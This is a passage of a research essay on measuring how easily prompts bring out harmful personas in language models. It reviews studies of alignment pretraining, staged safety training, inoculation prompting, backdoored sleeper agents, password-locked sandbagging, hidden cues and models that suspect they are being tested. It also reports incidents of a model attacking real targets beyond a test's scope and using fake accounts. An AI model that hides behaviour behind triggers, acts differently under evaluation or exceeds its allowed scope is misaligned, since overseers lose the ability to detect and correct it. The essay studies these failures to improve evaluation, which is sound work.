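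However, both tests push a trained character back towards the ordinary Assistant. Neither pushes a model trained to be loving towards villainy, so they don't measure how easily context can bring out a bad persona. They also score only the model's manner, so a model could explain how to defraud a pensioner and still get a top score from the classifier if it remained recognisably poetic. A deeply trained character isn't necessarily a safe one either, because the method entrenches the saboteur in the same way as the loving character.

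Maiya and colleagues also measured which traits the models preferred to express. They offered a model two traits, such as pedantic and supportive, told it to adopt one without saying which, and had another model identify its choice. Training on the loving character made the models choose kindly traits more often and traits such as arrogance less often, even though the written statements described only desired behaviour. This is weak evidence against Nardo's stronger claim that training towards a trait makes its opposite easier to bring out, because it shows only that the opposite traits became less common by default, while Nardo's claim is about what a prompt can bring out after training.

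Commercial models don't fill this gap. Claude Haiku 4.5 tends not to take on any persona, which may come from its character training, but outsiders have no version without that training to compare it with. Activation capping, which keeps a model close to its Assistant persona as it runs, made persona prompts less harmful, but it involves no further training.

### Better-behaved AI in the pre-training data

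Developers can also try to change which characters a base model predicts. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on about 550 billion tokens. They trained one model on ordinary web text and another on text with most discussion of AI filtered out. For two more, they added synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems behaved either well or badly in high-stakes situations.

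They tested the models on 4,174 scenarios, each with a well-behaved option and a misaligned one that would help an AI gain power or avoid shutdown. About two thirds of the scenarios had matching synthetic documents and the rest had none. The base models, told that they were an AI, chose the misaligned option at these rates:

| Training data | Scenarios with matching documents | Scenarios without |
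|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The good documents helped just as much in scenarios they had not covered. The benefit also lasted through post-training. All four models received the same fine-tuning and preference training. When a prompt then told them to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model chose the misaligned option 34% of the time, while the model trained on good documents chose it 9% of the time.

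Tice and colleagues changed what they call the alignment prior, the mix of aligned and misaligned behaviour a base model produces when told to act as a particular persona. This is close to the prior odds in the earlier formulas. The drop from 34% to 9% is only about 1.6 in log-odds. Each of Corvin's sample answers adds 1.5, so if the same change applied to him, reaching him would take about one more answer. The comparison is loose, since a rate of multiple-choice answers isn't the probability of a character, but it shows that a large improvement in default behaviour could leave a persona almost as easy to reach as before.

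The prior also predicted the finished model's behaviour poorly. The base model trained on documents about badly behaved AI was the worst of the four in the table, but after post-training it was the second best, choosing the misaligned option only 21% of the time, less often than the ordinary model. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for later training to target. When they added the bad documents only near the end of base training, the finished models were worse than the ordinary one, at 42% to 43%.

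The tests measure the persona of an AI assistant, and none of them uses context to replace it with a villain. There is some evidence of how far the effect spreads beyond that persona. The good documents lowered the base model's scores for Machiavellianism and psychopathy but hardly changed its scores on the Big Five traits. In a side experiment, the researchers added stories about a virtuous entity with an invented name to the training data. When they told the model that it was this entity, it behaved better than the ordinary model, though not nearly as well as an assistant trained on the main set of good documents. So training data can improve a character other than the Assistant, but it is still unknown whether improving the good characters makes the bad ones rarer.

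Good documents also did not protect the model against emergent misalignment, but the better behaviour survived further training on harmless data. The models are small, and choosing between two options is much simpler than acting over a long task. OpenAI's researchers used more realistic tests and found that similar documents made little difference.

### Training past the first words

Qi and colleagues found that safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of a reply. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026) tried to make safety training more robust by presenting the same data in a better order. They started with three open models of 8 to 9 billion parameters whose refusals other people had already removed, so the models had to relearn safe behaviour.

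Their data paired safe replies with unsafe ones. They ranked a pair as easy if the untrained model's reply was already closer to the safe one. They trained the model in three stages of increasing difficulty, adding harder pairs gradually within each stage. Preference training limits how far a model moves from a reference copy, and they updated that copy after each stage. They trained the comparison models on the same pairs in random order and kept the reference copy fixed.

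To measure depth, they calculated how much training had reduced the probability of each token in an unsafe reply:

suppression = log (probability before training) − log (probability after training)

Between positions 20 and 100, well past the opening, average suppression rose from 3.3 with ordinary preference training to 9.0 with staged training. These are natural logs, so a typical token in an unsafe reply became about 27 times less likely with ordinary training and about 8,000 times less likely with staged training. Some of this could be the side effect of preference training described earlier, in which preferred and rejected texts both become less likely. But that can't explain all of it, because staged training also widened the gap between safe and unsafe replies to about two and a half times its size under ordinary training.

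The deeper training reduced the rate of harmful answers on three safety benchmarks from 23.5% to 9.9%, and the average success rate of five jailbreak methods from 37.4% to 20.9%. When testers wrote a harmful opening to Qwen3 8B's reply, the model continued harmfully 23.5% of the time, down from 60%.

None of these measurements records which character was speaking. The invented company's model, trained to recover from Corvin's opening words, would also have scored well, even though a long run of his sample answers still made it answer as him. Suppression at later positions might help against that prompt, because Corvin has to write all of his advice, not just the first sentence. But Kumar and colleagues measured suppression after ordinary requests. Corvin's sample answers would make his next words much more likely, and nobody knows how much of the suppression would remain.

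A model can also become harder to manipulate without deeper training. *ShallowDefend* describes training models to write a short assessment of the user's intent and a decision to comply or refuse before each reply. The method relies on the opening's influence over the rest of the output. With one version of the training, Llama 3.1 8B gave safe replies in 90% of manipulative conversations on average, up from 60%. If such a model also resisted Corvin's sample answers, his crossing point would rise because the model had learned to check requests, but the Corvin persona might be as intact as before. The training also made the model refuse more harmless requests that sound dangerous, from 10% to about 20% on one test and from 30% to 54% on another, so some of the gain comes from general caution.

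### How much carries over?

Improvement on the kind of test that training prepared a model for is weak evidence about unfamiliar personas. Three of these studies allow a comparison between familiar and less familiar tests. The percentages are rates of misaligned or unsafe answers, and the falls are in natural log-odds:

| Training | Familiar test | Fall | Less familiar test | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
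| Documents about well-behaved AI (Tice and colleagues) | 45% to 9% | 2.1 | 40% to 6% | 2.3 |
| Staged training (Kumar and colleagues) | 16.5% to 4.4% | 1.5 | 29.7% to 7.5% | 1.7 |
| Decision before each reply (*ShallowDefend*, Llama) | 45.5% to 1.2% | 4.2 | 62.0% to 41.5% | 0.8 |

The rows have different starting points, so only comparisons within a row mean much. In the second row, the less familiar test covers kinds of harm that were rare in the training data, such as malware. Kumar and colleagues emphasise that the gain on this test was nearly twice as large in percentage points as the gain on the more familiar one. In log-odds the two gains are about the same, which suggests that the training carried over almost completely to the rarer harms, rather than working better where it had less data.

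The less familiar test in the third row is a collection of manipulative conversations unlike those used in training. The method did much better on two other unfamiliar collections, so a single unseen test can mislead in either direction. All three studies also keep the model in its usual assistant persona and vary the kind of harm or manipulation it faces. A test of reachability would vary the persona, which is a larger change.

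Anthropic's experiments on larger models show both outcomes. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried to stop Claude Sonnet 4 from taking harmful actions such as blackmail in fictional scenarios that tempted it to. Training on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which the assistant resisted the temptation reduced the rate of harmful actions only from 22% to 15%. When the assistant in the training data also reasoned openly about its values, the rate fell to about 3%, and with nearly three times as much data it fell to about 1%.

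They then trained the model on conversations much less like the test, in which a *user* faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives careful advice. Three million tokens of this worked as well as 85 million tokens of scenarios close to the test, and the model did better on a broader audit. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. Without a final step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave), the rate was 19%.

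In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories of admirable AI characters reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%. In a smaller model, the benefits of such documents lasted through reinforcement learning. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) reports that two models with identical fine-tuning can adopt different values, depending on which documents about their intended behaviour they were trained on beforehand. So fine-tuning alone doesn't determine how far safety training will generalise.

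Seven months after *Teaching Claude Why*, a colleague at the same company was more pessimistic. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two accounts are compatible, since Kutasov and colleagues report several failed attempts before the one that worked, and even their successes cover a limited set of scenarios and audits. Lindsey's statement about the general pattern comes from an announcement of research priorities, so it is weaker evidence than an experiment, but it may draw on many more attempts. Given both accounts, it is unsafe to assume that a method that sounds deep will make unfamiliar personas harder to reach.

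### A different name

In the *Teaching Claude Why* experiment most relevant to personas, Kutasov and colleagues made a very small change to a sabotage scenario, giving the AI either the name Claude or another name chosen at random. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often under the other names, although it still misbehaved fairly often as Claude.

A new name alone is little evidence that the model should play a villain, since it comes with no sample answers, biography or instruction to be evil. Kutasov and colleagues think the new name detaches the model from the character that safety training shaped, and that the model then falls back on its pre-training predictions of how an AI in a dramatic story behaves. In many such stories, the AI turns on people.

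They found a related gap after training models on the constitution. The models answered questions about what Claude believes differently from questions about what they themselves believe. The gap persisted even in Claude Opus 4.5, a later model that did very well on most of their alignment tests. They take this to mean that the model still doesn't fully identify with Claude.

If safety training attaches good behaviour mainly to one named character, more of it could improve Claude without improving any other character. Corvin's crossing point might still rise, because a stronger Claude takes more evidence to displace, but whatever replaced Claude would be as bad as before. The stories about admirable AIs were an attempt to improve the other characters too, and Kutasov and colleagues deliberately wrote them without reference to blackmail or the other test scenarios. To test this, researchers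 could run the name experiment on otherwise identical models trained with and without the stories. The attempt worked if the stories shrank the difference between Claude and the other names by making the others behave better.

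## When does the measure give the wrong answer?

The score alone doesn't show why a persona is hard or easy to bring out. If it takes forty sampled answers to bring out Corvin, training may have made him rare, or his appearance may depend on something the tester never put into the prompt. If he appears at once, training may have failed, or the developer may have wanted a model that can play a swindler in a novel.

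### Personas behind a cue

A backdoored model behaves well until a particular cue appears in its context. Hubinger and colleagues built such models in *Sleeper Agents* (2024), then tried to train the bad behaviour away. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that the behaviour survived fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, which uses inputs chosen to provoke bad behaviour.

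Greenblatt and colleagues (2024) hid abilities rather than malicious behavior. They trained password-locked models to imitate a weaker model unless the prompt contained a password. Fine-tuning on a few good demonstrations often recovered the hidden ability without the password.

Suppose an engineer trains the model to associate Corvin with the word "heliotrope", so that the word alone raises his probability from one in ten thousand to 99%, a shift of 13.8 in log-odds. The engineer also trains the model to answer as the Assistant whenever the word is missing, however many of Corvin's answers come first. Tests without the word would then find no crossing point for Corvin, even though he needs no examples when the word is present. Sampling more contexts would hardly help if the cue were ten random letters, because there are about 140 trillion such strings.

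Fine-tuning can help detect the Corvin persona. If a copy of the model becomes Corvin after far fewer training examples than a similar model that never had the persona, Corvin was probably there already. Without that comparison the result means little, since Hossain and colleagues could make every open model they tried harmful through fine-tuning. More safety training can't replace this check. It left the cue working in Hubinger and colleagues' models, so it could improve a reachability score without removing the persona.

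Berczi and colleagues made a persona of this kind without any training. They filled a prompt with equal numbers of facts about Hitler, marked with a formatting tag, and untagged answers from an ordinary AI. The model identified itself as Hitler in nearly all its answers to tagged questions, but stayed closer to the Assistant on untagged ones. Moving the tags to the AI's answers reversed the pattern, so the tags caused the difference.

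In their fine-tuned version, untagged answers from an ordinary AI strengthened the tagged persona instead of weakening it. The researchers think the model keeps separate odds for tagged and untagged text, but full separation would have left the persona's rate unchanged. The rate may have risen because, after many ordinary untagged answers, a tag is a stronger sign that a different kind of answer should follow. It is less certain that the untagged answers strengthened the persona than that they failed to weaken it. If this test used 100 answers per condition, as their other identity tests did, the rise of 12 percentage points is slightly less than two standard errors.

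### Cues that nobody planted

A model can acquire a cue by accident. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on recipes, a fifth of which were for fish and contained poison. The model gave no misaligned answers to general questions and did as well as the original on a test of truthfulness. But it gave some misaligned answers when the researchers changed the setting of the same questions to the sea. A bored user on a fishing trip got misaligned answers 8.7% of the time, compared with never for one on a road trip.

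The effect was larger when the training data mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. In GPT-4o, the rate of misaligned answers stayed below 0.4% even when 90% of the data was insecure code. With only 20% insecure code, asking the model to format its answer as a Python string raised the rate to 22.3%. This formatting instruction has nothing to do with malice, yet it shifted the log-odds by at least 4.3, about as much as three of Corvin's sample answers.

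Developers rarely train on insecure code deliberately, but large training sets mix some bad material with a lot of good material. Dubiński and colleagues also describe an experiment at Anthropic with models that had learned to cheat on programming tasks. Safety training on chat-like prompts removed the resulting misalignment from chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained when the models worked as agents. Persona tests are usually chats, so they could also miss misalignment that remains when models work as agents.

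Enough good training can weaken an accidental cue. When the researchers trained GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 helpful conversations, the model gave misaligned answers only 0.41% of the time when given the Python instruction. They emphasise that this is still well above the rate without the instruction, but it is also very low, which suggests that the later training did most of what a developer would want.

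A tester who knows the training data can include features of that data in ordinary questions, but an outsider has to guess them. Even a developer may not know which features matter. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists context-dependent misalignment that is harder to find than expected as a limitation of its assessment.

### What a filter does to the curve

Many chatbots have separate programs that block dangerous requests or replies. If a filter blocks a share f of a persona's replies, a tester who sees only the finished product records

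observed rate = (1 − f) × rate in the bare model

After ten sample answers, the safety-trained model answers as Corvin 99.7% of the time. A filter that catches 60% of his replies brings this down to 40%, so the measured rate never passes 50%. The tester would see a lower maximum and might conclude that training had taught the model to refuse. A filter that reacts to long runs of bad examples could make the curve rise and then fall, as Gemini 3.1 Pro's curve did.

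Two products can use the same model and still get different scores because their safeguards differ. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes them as one model with different safeguards, which are stricter for Fable in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. If a persona helped with hacking more often in one than in the other, the difference would come from the safeguards, not the training.

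The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) avoided this problem when it tested the hacking abilities of an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5, with the usual cyber safeguards switched off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model took actions outside the test's scope that affected real people and organisations. Few outsiders get this access, but the others can at least record blocked replies separately from refusals, if the product shows which is which.

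### Models that suspect a test

A prompt made up of thirty-two facts about Hitler's life and a question about gender roles looks very much like an experiment. If a model behaves differently when a prompt looks like an experiment, its score won't describe its behaviour with real users.

Suppose the model suspects a test in 96% of runs, and answers as Corvin in 2% of those runs and 30% of the rest. The tester records a rate of about 3% (0.96 × 2% + 0.04 × 30%), but the rate is ten times as high among users who give the model no reason to suspect a test.

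The 96% comes from a real test, but the other numbers are invented. In 96% of runs during UK AISI's pre-release testing, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report. This doesn't mean the model believed it was being evaluated or acted on that belief. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) presents the wider pattern as a weakening of several properties that make it possible to oversee AI systems.

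Anthropic's own audits come closer to measuring an effect on behaviour. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses a score based on the model's internal activity. A judge model found that Mythos 5.2 treated the situation as a test, and that this shaped a real choice, in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32% for Claude Opus 5. cheema objects that Anthropic doesn't report the direction or size of the change, so nobody can correct a score for it.

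It isn't obvious whether suspecting a test makes a model's behaviour look better or worse, but in one model it looked better. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) describes steering a 49-billion-parameter Nemotron model towards suspecting a test, which lowered its self-preservation score from 56.7% to 39.9%. Steering it away from suspicion changed little, perhaps because there was little suspicion to remove. The model mentioned being tested in under 1% of its unsteered answers.

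A model might also misbehave to please researchers who seem to want it to. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) offers some support for this. Steering OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B with features related to flattery increased its awareness of tests about as much as steering with features related to scheming. A model that plays Voldemort to please a tester would get a worse score than its behaviour elsewhere warrants.

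A tester shouldn't dismiss bad behaviour just because the model says the situation is fake. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the UK AISI incident in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned that the people it was attacking were simulated, but its reasons were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers recommend counting such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment.

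Good behaviour is harder to interpret when the model suspects a test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about whether newer models did better than Mythos 5 because of improved training or because they were aware of the test. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that behaviour inside a test can't show whether a model is reacting to superficial features of tests or adapting strategically. Evidence to tell these apart has to come from outside the test. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) describes collecting records of real use and checking whether models can tell them from test scenarios. A persona tester could insert the same facts or sample answers into records that the model can't tell from real use, and see whether the crossing point moves.

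### Reaching a persona on purpose

Developers who want their models to write fiction will train them to play villains, and better training may make those villains easier to reach. Two models could have equally thorough safety training, but one might follow 95% of instructions to play a character and the other only 60%. The more obedient model would score worse on a test that names Voldemort in the system prompt. Marie Curie would also be easier to reach in that model, so testing her as a harmless control would reveal the error.

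Inoculation prompting is a harder case because it deliberately ties a bad trait to a prompt. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) demonstrated it in *Inoculation Prompting* with answers to mathematics questions written in Spanish and in capital letters. They wanted the model to learn the capitals but not the Spanish, so they put an instruction to speak Spanish before every training example and removed it for testing. The model then answered in English, often still in capitals.

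They suggest that the instruction makes the Spanish less surprising, so the network is under less pressure to change in general. The same reasoning applies to personas. If the prompt asks for malice, a helpful Assistant and a malicious one would both write the insecure code, so the training example does little to change their relative odds. Tan and colleagues used a prompt that described the model as malicious, and it greatly reduced emergent misalignment after training on insecure code, on cheating at tasks and on odd artistic tastes. For insecure code, a prompt that described subtle errors in the code also worked, but a similar prompt that didn't mention the errors did not.

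Anthropic has started using the technique to train Claude, and Dubiński and colleagues report that it reduced emergent misalignment there by 75% to 90%. For reachability, the question is how the model behaves when it is given the training prompt, or something like it, again.

### What stays reachable after inoculation

In *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026) inoculated Qwen 2.5 7B while training it on five kinds of bad advice. The models gave misaligned answers 1.2% of the time without a system prompt and 48.1% of the time with the training prompt restored.

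This is partly the intended result, since the prompt asks for malice and the method ties malice to that prompt. Some of the 48.1% may also be plain obedience. Misaligned answers to innocent prompts are more worrying. Dubiński and colleagues inoculated GPT-4.1 against insecure code, then told it to be truthful or to seek the truth above all. These instructions brought out misaligned answers, but not in the original model or in one trained on secure code. A reachability test that used only a request for malice would not have distinguished an obedient model from one with a leftover persona.

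They also inoculated GPT-4.1 against the Hitler persona with an instruction to adopt an unexpected character when role-playing. All their questions included the formatting that normally brings that persona out. These are the results:

| Model and system prompt | Answers naming Hitler |
|---|---|
| Not inoculated, no system prompt | 31% |
| Inoculated, no system prompt | At most 1% in seven of ten training runs |
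| Inoculated, training prompt restored | Nearly 100% |
| Inoculated, told to be funny when role-playing | From 0% to 90%, depending on the run |

Even an instruction *never* to adopt unexpected characters brought the Hitler persona back at substantial rates. Inoculation had made the persona much rarer by default, but more common than without inoculation when the prompt contained a few particular words. Restoring the training prompt had a smaller effect on the model's values, raising misaligned answers only from 6% to 13%.

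A second inoculation prompt, which referred to well-known people of the twentieth century, worked much better. The persona disappeared in every run and returned only with prompts very close to the original. The outcome can depend heavily on wording, so a test of one inoculated model is weak evidence about the method.

Triggers seem to depend more on wording than on meaning in other settings too. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) inoculated a model at an earlier stage of training with prompts containing an invented token. Each of three new prompts containing the token increased misalignment, and negating the original prompt often failed to prevent it.

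Kwon and colleagues looked for a better way to predict which prompts are dangerous. They measured how similar the model's activations under each test prompt were to its average activations during the inoculated training. In the 7-billion-parameter model, this similarity had a rank correlation of 0.89 with the rate of misaligned answers, compared with 0.67 for similarity of meaning between the prompts. In a 14-billion-parameter model, the correlations were 0.77 and 0.51. They chose the layer with the strongest correlation, which may overstate how well activation similarity predicts misalignment. A developer could use this method to decide which of thousands of harmless prompts to test, but outsiders couldn't, because it requires the model's activations and its training prompts.

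A reachability score could also rank inoculated models backwards. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) cites earlier evidence that the more strongly a prompt brings out a trait before training, the better it inoculates against that trait. Dubiński and colleagues report that Bejjani tested a small Llama model and found that the prompts that best prevented misalignment also triggered it most strongly when restored. A tester who used those prompts would give the worst score to the model with the best default behaviour.

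Some changes to the training reduce how often the training prompt brings back misaligned answers. When GPT-4.1 learned from wrong answers it had written itself, restoring the prompt produced misaligned answers 11.6% of the time, compared with 21.6% when another model had written the wrong answers. In DeepSeek V3.1, training on answers that included their reasoning lowered the rate from 18.4% to 3.1%, though training on the answers without the reasoning also lowered it, to 6.3%. Gautam and colleagues designed a further step that restores the training prompt and teaches the model to reply as it would without the prompt. If that works, the persona should become harder to reach with the prompt and stay rare without it.

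Inoculation is therefore only sometimes a false alarm. If only the exact training prompt restores the persona, and users can't supply that prompt, the training has done roughly what its designers wanted. But if even a request for honesty restores the persona, the low default rate is misleading and the poor reachability score is right.

### What do jailbreaks prove?

Even when the measurement is sound, people can disagree about what it shows. Writers on AI safety have argued over the meaning of jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to do what its training should have prevented. Some take them as evidence against alignment by default, the view that capable models will readily learn human values because their training data are full of them.

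On this argument, a rule against helping people cause obvious, serious harm should be one of the easiest for a model to learn, because it is simple, the training data contain many examples of it, and developers have reinforced it for years. Yet models have broken it when a request was in another language, in the past tense or inside computer formatting. They also seem to detect the harm while they help. The conclusion is that they learned narrow habits of refusing in familiar situations instead of the rule itself.

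The argument is strong on generalisation, because a change of tense shouldn't matter to a model that follows the rule. It is weaker on whether the model recognises harm, because the internal signals that seem to show recognition may largely reflect the wording of a request, as Mishra and colleagues found. Some jailbreaks also work by deception. If a user invents a medical emergency that would justify helping, the model may have reasonable values but poor judgement about whom to believe. To identify these cases, a tester can ask whether the answer would have been right if the story were true, then repeat the request with the story made clearly false.

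Critics reply that only a character can be aligned, because a character has aims and a network that can produce many characters does not. If so, it is a mistake to ask whether a language model as a whole is aligned. On this view, a persona prompt replaces the Assistant with another character and leaves the Assistant's values unchanged.

This reply fits persona prompts fairly well, but it leaves several things out. Translating a request needn't introduce a new character. Danilov and colleagues found that the characters a small model played kept a core of the Assistant's features, so a persona may not completely replace the Assistant. And in the UK AISI incident, Mythos 5 attacked real people without anyone prompting it to play a villain. Its task was to retrieve protected data from a simulated network.

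Users also need the whole system to be safe, so alignment by default has to mean both that developers can easily make a good persona and that this persona stays in charge when people try to displace it. If prompts can easily reach a bad persona, that is strong evidence against the second claim but much weaker evidence against the first. The second claim can still hold if some prompts displace the good persona, as long as those prompts are hard to find.

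A third position is that jailbreaks turn the Assistant from a helpful character into a harmful one without undoing its training. If a jailbreak removed the training, the model should go back to continuing text like a base model and lose its other post-training habits too. In informal tests, those habits remained. GPT-4 tended to rhyme even when asked for a poem that didn't rhyme, and under a popular jailbreak it still rhymed, admitted the mistake and rhymed again. On this view, the jailbreak is even more superficial than the training because it changes only whether the character is helpful or harmful.

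Using a harmless side effect of training as a marker is clever. The evidence is thin because it covers only one habit in models from 2023 or earlier, but Arora and colleagues' measurements support the same conclusion. Even after many examples, the trained Llama model imitated a psychopath far better than its base model did, so the examples had not turned it back into the base model.

However, the rhyming test doesn't show that the *safety* training survived. Rhyming and refusing could depend on different changes to the network, and a prompt might cancel one without affecting the other. A better experiment would track several harmless habits from post-training as more of Corvin's sample answers are added to the prompt. If the habits fade along with the refusals, the context is counteracting post-training broadly. If only the refusals fade, a low crossing point shows that one part of the training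 is easy to override, not that all of it is shallow.

### Errors and controls

Some of these checks are open to anyone with access to a chatbot, while others need the network or its training data.

| Error | Cause | Control that would detect it |
|---|---|---|
| A hidden persona looks absent | It appears only after a password or another planted cue | Fine-tune a copy towards the persona and compare it with a similar model that never had it |
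| Misaligned training data seem to have done no harm | The test questions don't resemble those data | Add features of the data to ordinary questions, and repeat on a model trained without the bad data |
| Counter-evidence seems useless | The persona depends on a tag that the counter-evidence lacks | Repeat the test with and without the tag |
| Shallow training looks deep | A separate filter blocks the persona's replies | Test the bare model, or record blocked replies separately |
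| The score is too high or too low | The model suspects a test and changes its behaviour | Use contexts that the model can't tell from real use, and steer suspicion up and down |
| Obedience looks like weak safety training | The prompt tells the model to play a part | Give the same instruction with a harmless persona, and count practical help separately |
| Successful inoculation looks like failure | The tester restored the training prompt | Report that prompt separately from innocent and opposite ones, and run them all on the original model |
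| Gullibility looks like bad values | A false story makes helping seem right | Repeat the request with the story clearly false |
| Overridden refusals look like undone training | The test measures only harmful behaviour | Track harmless habits from post-training in the same contexts |
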